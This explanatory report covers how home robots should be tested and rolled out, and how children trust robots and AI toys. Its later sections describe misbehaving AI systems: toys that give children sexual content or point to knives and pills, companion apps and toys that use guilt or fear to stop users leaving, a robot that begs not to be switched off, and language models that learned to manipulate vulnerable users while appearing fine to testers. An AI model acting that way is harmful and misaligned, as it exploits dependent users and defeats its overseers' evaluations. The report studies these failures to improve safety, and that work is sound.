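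Simulation is better at finding failures than at ruling them out. Tsai and colleagues suggest starting with realistic chores and known accidents, then changing details such as the temperature of a glass or something the robot touched earlier. The software would keep the variations that came closest to harm and alter them further. 1X describes a simpler version: collecting the failures its robots have in homes and testing every new policy on them.

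One believable failure in simulation is enough reason to hold back an update. Running 30,000 simulated trials without a failure puts an upper bound on the failure rate only in the simulator, so physical tests still have to cover contact forces, slippery floors, sensor errors and falls. If a tester has to step in to prevent harm, Tsai and colleagues say the result should count as a rescue, not as a success for the robot.

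### Starting with a few homes

A version that passes the gate can go to a small number of homes before the rest. If 100 robots do 20 tasks a day, they complete 30,000 tasks in 15 days. But this trial exposes families to any faults the laboratory missed. Starting in adult-only homes protects children from the worst mistakes but teaches the maker little about how the robot behaves around children. A later stage has to include children, with their families' agreement and an adult in the room.

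Tasks in the same home aren't independent, so the number of homes matters as well as the number of tasks. Suppose an update is dangerous only in homes with an unusual kind of stair gate, and 1 home in 200 has one. There is a 61% chance that none of the 100 test homes has this gate, however many tasks the robots complete. The maker needs about 600 homes to have a 95% chance of including at least one with the gate.

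Makers should keep some robots on the old version while they roll out the new one. *Physical AI* recommends comparing the two groups, which helps separate the effects of the update from those of other changes, such as school holidays. It also warns that a better average across the fleet can hide worse performance in robots with one type of gripper. For example, if the rate of dropped objects falls from 2% to 1% in 90% of robots but rises from 2% to 6% in the other 10%, the average still improves to 1.5%. For the same reason, makers should check results from homes with small children separately.

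Injuries are too rare to give much early warning, so the maker also needs to monitor more common events, such as near misses and how often the safety filter intervenes. If the filter normally intervenes in 1% of tasks, 100 robots doing 20 tasks a day each should produce about 20 interventions a day. A rise to 40 would be noticeable within a day or two. The maker should also investigate a fall to zero, because the filter may have stopped working.

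### Going back to an earlier version

Qin and colleagues also tested automatic rollback, which returns a system to an earlier version when the new one does badly. Their software rolled back if the score fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It caught 9 of the 12 damaged versions and raised no false alarms. The three it missed were all in the same run, where each drop stayed within 15%. Rollback can act only after the worse version is in use, so it can't replace a gate. After a serious injury or a near miss with a child, a maker should stop the rollout without waiting for a trend.

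Restoring a robot's old weights may not restore its old behaviour. *Physical AI* recommends restoring the whole set of software and settings that worked together, checking the robot's calibration and running a physical test before it returns to service. Qin and colleagues add that the surroundings may have changed since the old version was trained. For example, a policy that was tested before the family's baby could walk may no longer be safe.

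Updates and rollbacks should also account for the robot's memory. In Zhang and colleagues' system, notes written while testing a rejected version could make the robot less likely to use the restored one. Their software marks such notes as unverified after every update or rollback so the robot can check them again.

A robot shouldn't switch versions while it is holding a hot pan or walking downstairs. If an AI toy depends on another company's language model, the toymaker can reverse a model update only while that company still offers the old version.

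### Recording what each robot is running

A maker can't reliably reverse an update unless it knows what each robot was running before, and the model's name isn't enough to tell it. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) argues that two robots with identical weights have different policies if their software converts the model's output into movement differently. It therefore proposes a record that includes a digital fingerprint of the weights, along with the movement scaling, the gripper settings, how often the robot receives a command, and how long it holds each one.

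The record should also trace where the behaviour came from. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a system that links each new policy to its predecessor, its training data and its test results. Software recommends whether to deploy the policy, hold it, roll it back or collect more data, and a person confirms any deployment or rollback. If a maker later discovers that a batch of household recordings included children being hurt in rough play, it could use such a record to find every policy trained on that batch.

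*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a 96-robot system in which robots with the same task share a policy, but individual robots may run different versions of it as learning proceeds.

### When every home has its own version

Central testing becomes impractical if each robot adapts its own weights. With 10,000 robots changing every month, 30,000 trials for each would mean 300 million trials a month. Tests of the factory version are also weak evidence about a robot that has since spent six months learning from one family.

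One remedy is bounded adaptation, in which the robot may adjust only a few settings within ranges that the maker has tested. It might learn how fast to walk, between 0.2 and 0.4 m/s, or how high to hold a tray. Five such settings have 32 combinations of highest and lowest values, so testing each combination 300 times takes 9,600 trials. Ten settings have 1,024 combinations and need about 307,000 trials. Testing only the extremes could still miss a danger in the middle of a range. Limiting how far the weights can change instead is less reassuring, because a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour.

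The robot could also test each update itself. Zhang and colleagues had a real robot arm test each new version in ten attempts at its task, with the old version as a fallback. Ten clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 26%, and in a home the family would be present for the test. A robot also can't safely use live trials to find out whether it would hit a child. It could instead run the new version on stored scenes with its motors off and reject that version if the proposed movements were unsafe. This would catch some obvious mistakes, but it wouldn't show how a person or object would respond to the robot's movements.

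The maker could also freeze the weights and let the robot learn only through stored memory. Every robot would then run a policy that has passed the central tests, and an owner could read or delete what it has learned. Experiments with language models have shown that memory can still make a model less cautious, so pre-release tests should include robots loaded with realistic, outdated and misleading notes. Limiting notes to simple facts such as "cups: left cupboard", and storing permissions separately, would reduce this risk.

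Frozen weights with limited memory are currently the easiest design to justify for a robot strong enough to hurt a child. The drawback is that the robot can't learn a new physical skill from its family and has to wait for a central update.

### A precedent from medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already approve certain changes to a medical device's software before the manufacturer makes them. Normally, a manufacturer has to submit a new application if a software change could significantly alter the device's safety and effectiveness, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer uses its first application to describe the changes it expects to make later. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another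 application.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The law firm Ballard Spahr notes that labelling and quality system obligations also apply.

A robot maker could write a similar plan for monthly retraining on kitchen tasks. The plan would list the objects the robot may learn to handle and the limits that stay fixed. It would also describe the tests, including those with children, and the results that would block a release. The assessment of effects would have to cover any dangerous tasks that a new skill makes possible. A change outside the plan, such as letting the robot lift a baby, would need new approval.

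Agreeing on the tests before seeing the results would also work for home robots, because it makes it harder for a maker to lower its standards when an update is late. The tests themselves are harder to adapt. A developer can quickly run a new version of X-ray-reading software on thousands of stored images, but a robot's movements change what happens next, so recordings can't fully replace physical trials. A home robot sold as an ordinary consumer product also doesn't go through FDA review, so an independent laboratory or another regulator would have to check the plan.

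### What makers publish about testing updates

1X has published more than a slogan about how it evaluates new models. Its technical report describes blind comparisons in which operators run a randomly chosen model on the same robot without knowing which one it is. On one task, picking up objects and dropping them into a container, it scores each model as

$$\frac{\text{successes} - 3 \times \text{resets} + 0.3 \times \text{attempts}}{\text{attempts}}$$

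where a reset means that a person had to step in after repeated failures or when the robot got stuck. The formula has no term for harm, so a robot that swung its arm too close to someone would lose no points if it still picked up the object.

1X says in its report that robots in customers' homes must be safe, but it doesn't describe a maximum rate of harm, tests with child dummies, a staged release or a rollback procedure. 1X may have all of these internally, and other makers may have published more. But a parent can't tell from the report what an update must pass before it reaches a home with a toddler.

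## How children trust, obey and become attached to robots

The tests a robot must pass before release check what the robot does, but whether a mistake hurts a child can also depend on what the child does next. If a robot wrongly tells a six-year-old that a pan has cooled down, the child might believe it and touch the pan, doubt it but touch the pan anyway, or ask a parent.

### What researchers measure

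Studies of children and robots mostly measure five things. Trust is whether a child accepts what the robot tells them, such as the name of an unfamiliar object. Conformity is going along with others in public even when the child can see they are wrong. Disclosure is what a child reveals to the robot, such as a secret or a worry. Attachment is an emotional bond, which researchers usually judge from hugs, talk of friendship and reactions to separation. Learning is what the child still knows afterwards. A child can score high on one measure and low on another, for instance by hugging a robot but ignoring its advice.

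Most experiments last less than an hour and use a robot the child has never met. Children may pay far more attention to a new robot than they would after a month, which is called the novelty effect. Trust and attachment could also take months to grow, so a short session can overstate or understate a robot's influence. Many experiments use recorded videos or a hidden human operator, which makes the robot more fluent than a product would be.

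### Agreeing with robots that are wrong

In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) used robots to repeat an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Each participant sat at a table with three Naos, humanoid robots 58 cm tall, and said aloud which of three lines on a screen was the same length as a fourth. The robots answered first, and in 12 of the 18 rounds all three gave the same wrong answer.

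Of the 43 children, aged 7 to 9, 21 did the task alone and 22 did it with the robots. The children with robots did worse in the 12 rounds where the robots were wrong but not in the other six, so distraction alone doesn't explain the difference. When the robots were wrong, 74% of these children's wrong answers (not 74% of the children) matched the robots' answer. Each round offered two wrong lines, so random mistakes would have matched only about half the time.

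Unlike the children, the 20 adults who sat with robots did about as well as the 20 who worked alone. Another 20 adults sat with three people who were secretly working for the researchers. These adults made more mistakes, and 83% of those mistakes matched the group's answer.

No children did the task with other children, so the experiment can't show whether robots influence a child as much as classmates do. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who introduced the robots. This makes little difference for a family, because an adult usually introduces the home robot too. All the children came from one school, and the age at which this kind of conformity begins or ends is unknown.

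Although a home is more likely to have one robot than three that agree, a family might own a robot, an AI toy and a smart speaker that all use the same language model and give the same wrong answer. In Asch's experiments, conformity dropped sharply when one person broke with the group. A home robot should therefore make it easy for a child to disagree. If a child says the pan is still hot, the robot should check again or send the child to an adult, not just repeat itself. Testers can play the robot recordings of children contradicting it, some correctly and some incorrectly, and see how it responds.

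### How quickly children stop trusting a robot

Children notice when a robot is unreliable. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024), 168 children aged 4 to 7 played a word game over video calls with a recorded partner, either a woman or a Nao robot. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three made-up names for a strange object, the child chose a name, and a bell or buzzer signaled whether the child was right. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

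In the first round, 62% of the children followed the robot's suggestion and 61% followed the woman's, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Most children still took their partner's next suggestion after its first mistake, but after the second, only 25% to 43% of the children in each robot group did, which is about chance.

Older children were more sceptical. Each extra year of age reduced the odds of following the partner by about a quarter, even before it had made a mistake. For example, if a four-year-old followed it 80% of the time, a similar seven-year-old would follow it about 62% of the time. The older children were also more sceptical than 168 adults who played the game.

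This seems to contradict the line experiment, in which children gave in to robots and adults didn't, but the conditions were different. In the line experiment, children could see the right answer and faced three robots that disagreed with them. In the word game, they didn't know the answer, had one partner and found out at once whether they were right. Children rarely get such immediate feedback on what a robot tells them at home. A child who asks whether a berry is safe to eat may find out that the robot was wrong only by eating it, so parents shouldn't count on children to detect dangerous advice.

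The word game also resembles an update that makes a reliable robot worse. The child has learned to trust the old version and has no reason to doubt the new one until it makes a mistake. A release gate should therefore include safety questions that earlier versions answered correctly, worded as a child would ask them.

In a study by Flanagan and colleagues, robot and human partners gave children wrong answers. Some then admitted the mistake, some also apologised, and others gloated that they had done it on purpose. Six- and seven-year-olds trusted an apologetic robot more than an apologetic woman, although both went on being wrong. The size of this difference is very uncertain, but a robot that apologises convincingly could keep a child's trust while remaining unreliable. After giving dangerous advice, a robot should correct it, tell an adult and stop advising the child on that subject until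 someone has fixed the fault.

Other studies disagree about how trust changes with age:

| Study | Children | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more* | 120, aged 3 to 5 | All ages trusted accurate robots and humans about equally; younger children trusted inaccurate robots less than inaccurate humans |
| Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) | 111, aged 3 to 6 | When a robot and a human were both reliable, children leaned towards the robot |
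| Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* | Three- and five-year-olds | Five-year-olds followed an accurate robot; three-year-olds hesitated to choose it over an inaccurate human |

PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* adds that the younger children in the experiment by Stower and colleagues preferred the robot more strongly, which is hard to reconcile with the hesitancy of the three-year-olds in the last row. The designs differ, since some children had to choose between two informants and others judged only one. Together, the studies suggest that by about five, children care more about whether an informant has been right than whether it is human. A robot's shape may not matter much either. *Preschoolers and competent robot* (Huang, 2023) describes an experiment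 in which children responded similarly to a humanoid robot and one shaped like a truck.

What adults tell children about a robot may matter more. *The Minds That Matter* (2025) reports that children rated robots more highly as sources of information and as social partners when researchers described the robots as having some mental capacity. In the word game, children who believed the robot knew a lot of answers trusted it more, but believing it could think made no difference. A maker therefore shouldn't tell children that its robot knows everything, and the robot should be able to admit when it doesn't know.

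### Friendship, secrets and a robot in a closet

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, studied how children think a robot should be treated. They had 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. It showed the child an aquarium, chatted, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave. Then an experimenter interrupted the robot's turn in the game and put it in a closet, while it protested that this was unfair and said it was scared of the dark. A researcher interviewed each child for 50 minutes afterwards.

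A hidden person was controlling Robovie the whole time. When the interviewer mentioned this possibility, 81% of the children rejected it.

| Share of children who said | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| I might go to Robovie for comfort if I were sad | 53% | 60% | 52% |
| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
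| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |

With only 30 children in each group, a ten-point difference could easily be due to chance. But the 15-year-olds were clearly less inclined to treat Robovie as a being with feelings and moral claims. Willingness to seek comfort from it or tell it a secret fell much less with age, so a maker can't assume that teenagers will keep private matters from a robot just because they know it is a machine.

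The children placed Robovie somewhere between a person and a thing. Overall, 54% thought that putting it in the closet was wrong, while 98% said the same about a person and none objected to putting away a broom. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test for moral reasoning, in which the child had to give a reason based on fairness or harm and think the act would be wrong even in a country where it was normal. By that test, 31% had a moral objection to putting the robot in the closet and 74% to putting the person there. Most children also accepted that people could own and sell Robovie.

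The experimenters wrote Robovie's protest to see how children would respond. In a product, the same protest could make a child reluctant to switch off a malfunctioning robot. A home robot should therefore never claim to be frightened or hurt when someone turns it off or puts it away. Some AI toys already manipulate children by discouraging them from leaving.

Children may also keep quiet when a robot is wrong. In a planned mistake, Robovie complimented each child on their "orange" shoes, which weren't orange, and 58% of the children didn't correct it. When asked why, 37% said they had wanted to be polite or had found the situation awkward. One said they had only just met Robovie and didn't want to embarrass him. During the closet scene, fewer than 5% of the children said anything, even though more than half later said what happened was wrong.

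A robot that learns from its family will record many of its mistakes as successes if its software counts a lack of correction as approval, especially with polite children. The robot should learn only from clear feedback, and an adult should confirm anything that affects safety.

### An AI toy with young children

The robots in these experiments followed scripts or a hidden operator's commands. Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge instead watched young children play with a toy that used a language model to reply. Their report, *AI in the Early Years*, was published in March 2026 (CHIA, *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards*, 2026). The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes it as the first systematic study of how such toys may affect development up to the age of five.

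The researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres as they played with Gabbo, Curio's plush toy, and then interviewed each child and a parent. The children were aged 3 to 5, according to Sim's *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns*. The team also surveyed early-years educators and talked with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities.

Gabbo was bad at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. It also struggled when several people played, because it sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's. Several children became visibly frustrated when it didn't seem to be listening.

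The toy also responded badly when children expressed feelings. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard and answered that it was "a happy little bot". When a five-year-old said they loved it, the toy answered with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". Goodacre worries that children may tell a toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult, and get no comfort from either.

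The first reply came from a speech recognition error, while the second probably came from a safety rule working as intended. Gibson told Dezeen, in *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns*, that the rule may be an overcorrection. Gibson doesn't think a toy should tell a child it loves them back, and suggested that it could call the remark sweet, explain that it is a toy without feelings like the child's, and offer a hug. Families would have to test whether this works, since a three-year-old may not understand the explanation.

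AI toys may also have benefits. Most of the parents and educators thought the toys could help children's communication skills, and *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* reports that people working in the sector thought they might have a role in language. These are only expectations. To find out whether a toy improves children's vocabulary, researchers would need to test the children's vocabulary before and after months of use and compare the results with those of children who had no such toy.

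Goodacre and Gibson kept the sample small so that they could observe each child closely. This helped them discover problems, but 14 children are too few to estimate well how common those problems are. A problem that none of the 14 had could still affect almost one in five children. The study also covered only one toy, whose replies may have changed if anyone has since updated its language model.

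The report recommends limiting how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them, and keeping toys in shared rooms where parents can listen. The Childhood Trust's *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide* adds a recommendation that companies supplying language models give access only to toymakers that show they design ethically.

The failures with Gabbo suggest a more specific requirement: when a child under six expresses sadness, fear or pain, the toy must acknowledge it in simple words and encourage the child to go to an adult. A tester could play the toy 300 recordings of young children expressing these feelings, including mumbled speech and speech with a television on in the background. If the toy responded properly to all of them, its failure rate for similar recordings would probably be below about 1%. The test should also include make-believe,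 such as a child announcing that a teddy bear is sad, because a toy that sent the child to an adult every time would ruin the game.

### Robots in family homes

Two studies from 2026 put robots in homes for several days. In the longer one, Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues lent a small social robot called Misty II to ten families for about a week (*Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities*). Each family had at least one child aged 9 to 12. The robot went through a checklist before school, asked about the school day and helped plan the next one.

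Several parents thought the robot, Misty, got richer answers from their children than they did. One told their daughter that she rarely talked to them about schoolwork but had told Misty how she did on a test. A father said his own questions about the day would not have gotten the same answers, and when he demonstrated, his daughter made a silly noise. Parents could learn more about school by listening nearby.

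This finding comes from interviews, and Xu and colleagues didn't compare how children answered the same questions from a robot and from a parent. The families had also helped design the robot, which may have made them view it more favourably, and most had above-average incomes. Even if the effect is real, it could be good or bad for a family. A child who opens up to the robot at the kitchen table may start a conversation with a parent, but one who does so alone in a bedroom may have less reason to talk to a parent later. The robot should therefore encourage children to share important news with their family, and researchers should measure whether they do.

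The study's week of safe use is weak evidence that an unsupervised robot would be safe, because researchers were monitoring this one. Every night, a researcher checked the robot's logs and the family's settings, and the team examined the conversations to make sure the children were safe. Ordinary customers wouldn't have this safeguard. Checking 10,000 robots for ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours a night, and it would let strangers read what children said at home. An automatic check could replace most of this reading, but its developer would first have to show that it catches what a careful human reader would.

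Parents also wanted control that the robot couldn't offer. While testing an early version, one father asked whether he could stop it from answering his daughter's homework questions, and she begged him not to. The robot said it couldn't turn that ability off and suggested that she try the work herself first. A parent should be able to set such a limit, and a child shouldn't be able to talk the robot out of it.

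The second study dealt more directly with obedience. In *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) placed a wheeled robot called Temi in eight homes for about four days, where it delivered 77 reminders about things like bedtime and screen time. Five families felt that children accepted reminders more readily from the robot than from their parents. One mother said her daughter laughed about a reminder from the robot instead of arguing.

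But the children didn't always obey the robot. One told it to shut up when it announced bedtime. Another took his iPad upstairs, where the robot couldn't go, possibly to avoid its screen-time reminders. A third said the robot couldn't hit him, so its reminders had little force unless it told his parents.

Some reminders were wrong or went to the wrong person. The robot once gave a daughter her mother's reminder after mistaking her for her mother, and it warned a boy about screen time when he was reading a book. These mistakes were harmless, and the boy found his funny. But another family had asked the robot to remind their son to take his medicine. If a robot gave that reminder to a younger brother who tends to do what it tells him, he could take his brother's dose. A home robot should send medicine reminders to an adult, or confirm who is listening and have an adult hand over the dose.

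Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens once families get used to a robot. Even within a week, children used Misty's jokes and dances less after the first days, while their use of the morning checklist dropped less because it fitted an existing routine. Families in the four-day study said they couldn't judge the robot's long-term effect.

### When the robot goes away

Children can become attached to robots quickly. Early in the week with Misty, a ten-year-old told the robot that it was her new best friend and like a sibling who wasn't annoying. After four days with Temi, another child called it a member of the family and went to hug it goodbye. Only one parent in the Misty study asked what would happen if a robot stayed for a year and then left.

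Embodied, a Californian company, sold a small companion robot called Moxie for about $800 to families with children aged roughly 5 to 10. Moxie relied on remote servers to hold a conversation. In December 2024, Embodied told customers that it was closing because an expected investment had fallen through, and that their robots would soon stop working. It gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children. Some parents posted videos of their children crying as they said goodbye to the robot.

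The videos show that losing a robot can distress a child, but not how often this happens or how long it lasts, since parents are more likely to post a tearful goodbye than an indifferent one. Embodied later released software that let owners with some technical skill run Moxie from their own computers. This helped some families, but whether a child's robot keeps working shouldn't depend on having a parent who can set up a server.

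The maker of a companion robot for children should plan how the service will end before selling the first robot. It could set aside enough money to run the servers for, say, six months after the company closes, and build in a simpler offline mode that keeps the robot's voice and the child's favourite games. Xu and colleagues recommend preparing families for the end of a research study and thinking about how to explain the robot's departure. Makers should do the same, and test their explanation with children. The robot shouldn't tell a child that it is dying or ask the child to save it.

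An update can cause a smaller loss of the same kind. If a new language model changes how a companion robot talks, or a rollback erases its memory of a child's stories, the child may feel that a friend has disappeared or forgotten them. No experiment appears to have tested this with home robots. Still, a maker could tell parents about changes to the robot's voice, personality or memory before they take effect.

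### Could a robot be a nanny?

The philosophical debate about these bonds goes back to *The Crying Shame of Robot Nannies*, a 2010 paper by Noel and Amanda Sharkey. Their main argument was that leaving a child almost entirely in a robot's care could harm the child's emotional development. A robot that entertains and watches a child makes it easier for busy parents to leave the child with it for longer, but young children develop secure attachments through people who notice their signals and respond sensitively. A robot can imitate this response without understanding the child. The Sharkeys also objected to deceiving children about what a robot feels, to the loss of privacy and to letting robots restrain children.

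Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, replied in the same journal that robot nannies probably wouldn't do much psychological damage. Much of the disagreement depends on how many hours a robot would replace human care, since an hour of stories while a parent cooks is very different from ten hours a day alone with a machine.

There is good evidence that robots can help children in limited roles. Flanagan and colleagues cite experiments in which robots taught toddlers and preschoolers new words. Vollmer and colleagues cite work in which robots encouraged social behaviour in autistic children. In the Misty study, nine of ten families felt that the robot helped them learn about school or keep track of it. But these robots did specific jobs, usually with adults nearby, so their success doesn't answer the Sharkeys' objection to robots that replace parents.

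The evidence for harm is also incomplete. Gabbo's response to a sad three-year-old is evidence that a machine may miss a child's signals, but not that missing them for a few minutes harms the child. A better model might also miss fewer. It would be unethical to leave babies with robots for months to find out, so the Sharkeys' conclusion about near-total care rests mostly on what psychologists know about neglected children, which is a reasonable basis for caution.

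A maker shouldn't sell a home robot as a substitute for a babysitter. If the robot detects that a young child is alone with it, it should alert an adult and keep trying until someone responds. It shouldn't pick up the child, because nobody has shown that it can do so safely. It also may not recognise that the child is choking. The alert needs a backup in case the family's Wi-Fi fails.

Researchers could test whether robots gradually replace some of the time families spend together, which is the more likely danger. They could give robots to half of a group of families immediately and to the other half a year later, and record short samples of conversation at home in both groups, with everyone's consent. If, after several months, parents and children in the first group talked to each other less than those in the second, there would be much stronger evidence for limiting daily use than there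 is now.

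## Manipulation of children, older people and other dependent users

A robot can easily influence a child who loves it or an older person who talks to little else all day. Manipulation means influencing people by exploiting their weakness or dependence instead of giving them reasons. A robot that tells a boy to wear a coat because it is raining is persuading him. If it says it will be sad unless he stays inside to play, it is manipulating him, because the sadness is invented and would sway only someone who cares about the robot.

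Reminders can be legitimate or manipulative. "It's eight o'clock, time for your tablets" gives a fact that the person can act on or ignore. Repeating it every two minutes until a confused woman gives in wears her down. Care is harder to classify, because good carers often influence people without giving reasons. A nurse may sing to a man with dementia to distract him while changing a dressing. It helps to ask whose interests the influence serves, and whether the person would object if they understood how it worked. Few people would object to the nurse's singing, but many would object if a robot sang to get them to renew a subscription.

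### How a robot can learn this without anyone intending it

Suppose a companion robot can choose among several replies when someone says goodbye, and its maker trains it to increase use. If $c$ is what the robot has stored about the person and $T$ is how many more minutes they stay, training pushes the robot towards the reply

$$a^*(c) = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[T \mid a, c]$$

A robot rewarded for keeping people in conversation can learn to exploit loneliness without being told to. Suppose a plain goodbye keeps users for one more minute on average. "I'll be lonely without you" annoys most users, who stay for only half a minute, but the 2% who dread being alone stay for ten. The lonely reply averages about 0.7 minutes, so a robot that treats everyone alike learns to say a plain goodbye. If the robot remembers which users dread being alone, it learns to use the lonely reply on them.

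In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A tester who talked to such a model as a confident adult would find nothing wrong. Filtering the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

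The experiment involved no robots. A robot could also move, so if rolling into a doorway or raising its arms kept a child in the room, the same training would reinforce those movements. With fleet learning, 10,000 robots that each hear three goodbyes a day would supply 30,000 trials daily.

### What US PIRG found in AI toys

The most detailed public tests of AI toys come from the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the group bought four toys. One, Robot MINI, couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to be tested. The others were Grok (unrelated to the chatbot of that name), a plush rocket from Curio; Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a screen; and Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy.

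Researchers tested the toys by talking to them, with the user's age set to five on the two toys that had an age setting. They asked where to find dangerous objects, raised adult topics in both short chats and conversations of ten minutes to an hour, and told the toys they wanted to leave.

| November 2025 | Grok | Miko 3 | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous objects it helped to locate | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Plastic bags, matches, knives, pills |
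| Adult topics in long conversations | Mostly kept to its limits | Forgot the conversation after a few exchanges at most | Discussed sex in explicit detail |
| When the user wanted to leave | Sometimes proposed another activity | Sometimes protested or offered to come along | Said it would be there later |
| Reward for daily use | None | "Gems" to exchange for stickers | None |

Kumma normally ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the researchers switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, it also explained step by step how to light a match, while saying that matches were for grown-ups. In short chats, it tended to give a little information about adult topics and then change the subject. In longer ones, it introduced sexual ideas that the researcher hadn't mentioned.

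Miko 3 discouraged people from leaving much more strongly. When a researcher asked "Can I go now?", it put on a scared face, covered it with its hands and rocked from side to side. Asked how it would feel if the user left, it said it would be very sad. When a researcher said they wanted to play with friends, it started a nursery rhyme video. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company had designed that response to hold a child's attention or the robot had picked the wrong reply, but it makes little difference to the child.

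The toy with the weakest limits on content was also the least clingy, so a toy's result on one problem is a poor guide to its result on the other. Miko 3's poor memory also made it safer in one respect, because nobody could lead it gradually towards a forbidden topic.

The parental controls didn't make up for this. The researchers paid for Miko's subscription and set a limit of 30 minutes a day, but the robot kept running past it because the limit applied only to part of the phone app. In a week when they used the robot for over an hour, the app showed 19 minutes of use.

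These tests show what the toys can do, but not how often they do it. The researchers didn't report how many times they asked each question, the answers varied between attempts, and a child is unlikely to ask some of the sexual questions.

FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its toys, and OpenAI suspended the company's access to its models. Less than two weeks later, Kumma was back on sale with newer OpenAI models after what FoloToy called an "end-to-end safety audit", according to Landymore in *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*. OpenAI told PIRG that its policies require customers to keep minors safe and that it offers tools for detecting harmful content. FoloToy said it used its own moderation system instead.

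PIRG's December 2025 follow-up added the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a toy for children aged three and up. In a conversation that started with *Peppa Pig*, the bunny discussed sexual practices after about 20 minutes, compared with ten for Kumma. Alilo said it was carrying out a rigorous review. Landymore also reports that Miko 3 shivered as if in dismay when a user wanted to leave, and said it was alive and sentient when asked.

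The November 2026 report covered new tests of seven toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) recounts that the Alilo bunny again gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to look for bleach and knives. A $120 panda from GoLabs listed ten places to find knives. Both toys' limits became less reliable as conversations went on. But Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

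Miko 3 had also improved. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that it protested less often at the end of a conversation and that parents could switch off its chatbot completely. Miko replied that its robot beats leading general-purpose models on the company's own child-safety tests, and that PIRG had found the robot's limits the most consistent. Amazon still removed toys from Miko, Curio, Alilo and several other brands. It continued to sell AI companions for adults, although some adults are as easy to exploit as children.

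Kumma's improvement is encouraging because it suggests a cheap toy can stay within its limits through a long conversation. Alilo's second failure is a good reason for someone other than the maker to repeat the test after a fix.

Most parents don't seem to want toys that act as friends. In a poll by Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for children, 22% of parents wanted AI toys to be companions and 56% explicitly did not.

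### Goodbyes in companion apps

PIRG noticed the replies urging users to stay but didn't count them. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) counted such replies in phone apps for adults in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had a GPT model play a human user in 1,200 chats across six apps and say goodbye at the end of each. People then read the apps' replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six types.

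In some replies, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something the user would miss. In others, it implied that it would be hurt if the user left, pressed the user with questions, or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. In the sixth type, it pretended to hold the user back, for instance by writing that it had grabbed their arm.

Across the five apps sold mainly for companionship, about 37% of replies used at least one of these tactics, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed to improve wellbeing, used none, so a conversational product evidently doesn't need them.

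The researchers then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app. A maker that measures success by minutes of use would therefore count the extra time some customers spent irritated as success.

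It is uncertain how much of this applies to robots, because the study measured typed replies and adults, and an app can't detect whether its user is late for school. The first five types need only speech, and some AI toys already use them. An app can only pretend to do the sixth, but a humanoid could physically take hold of someone's arm. In a family home, a parent may overhear the robot and stop it, but a person living alone doesn't have that protection.

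### Persuasion by a robot in the room

A physical robot seems to be more persuasive than the same character on a screen. In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge et al., 2011), people were more likely to follow a robot's odd request to throw a stack of books in the bin when the robot was in the room than when they saw it on video. Li (2015) reviewed experiments of this kind and also found that robots in the room were generally more persuasive than robots on a screen.

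The closest experiment to a manipulative goodbye is *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann and colleagues, 2018). Adults did tasks with a Nao robot and could then switch it off. For 43 of them, the robot said it was afraid and begged them not to. Thirteen of the 43 left it on, and the others took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot hadn't objected. These adults had known the robot for a few minutes, so a child who has lived with one for a year might find it even harder to switch off.

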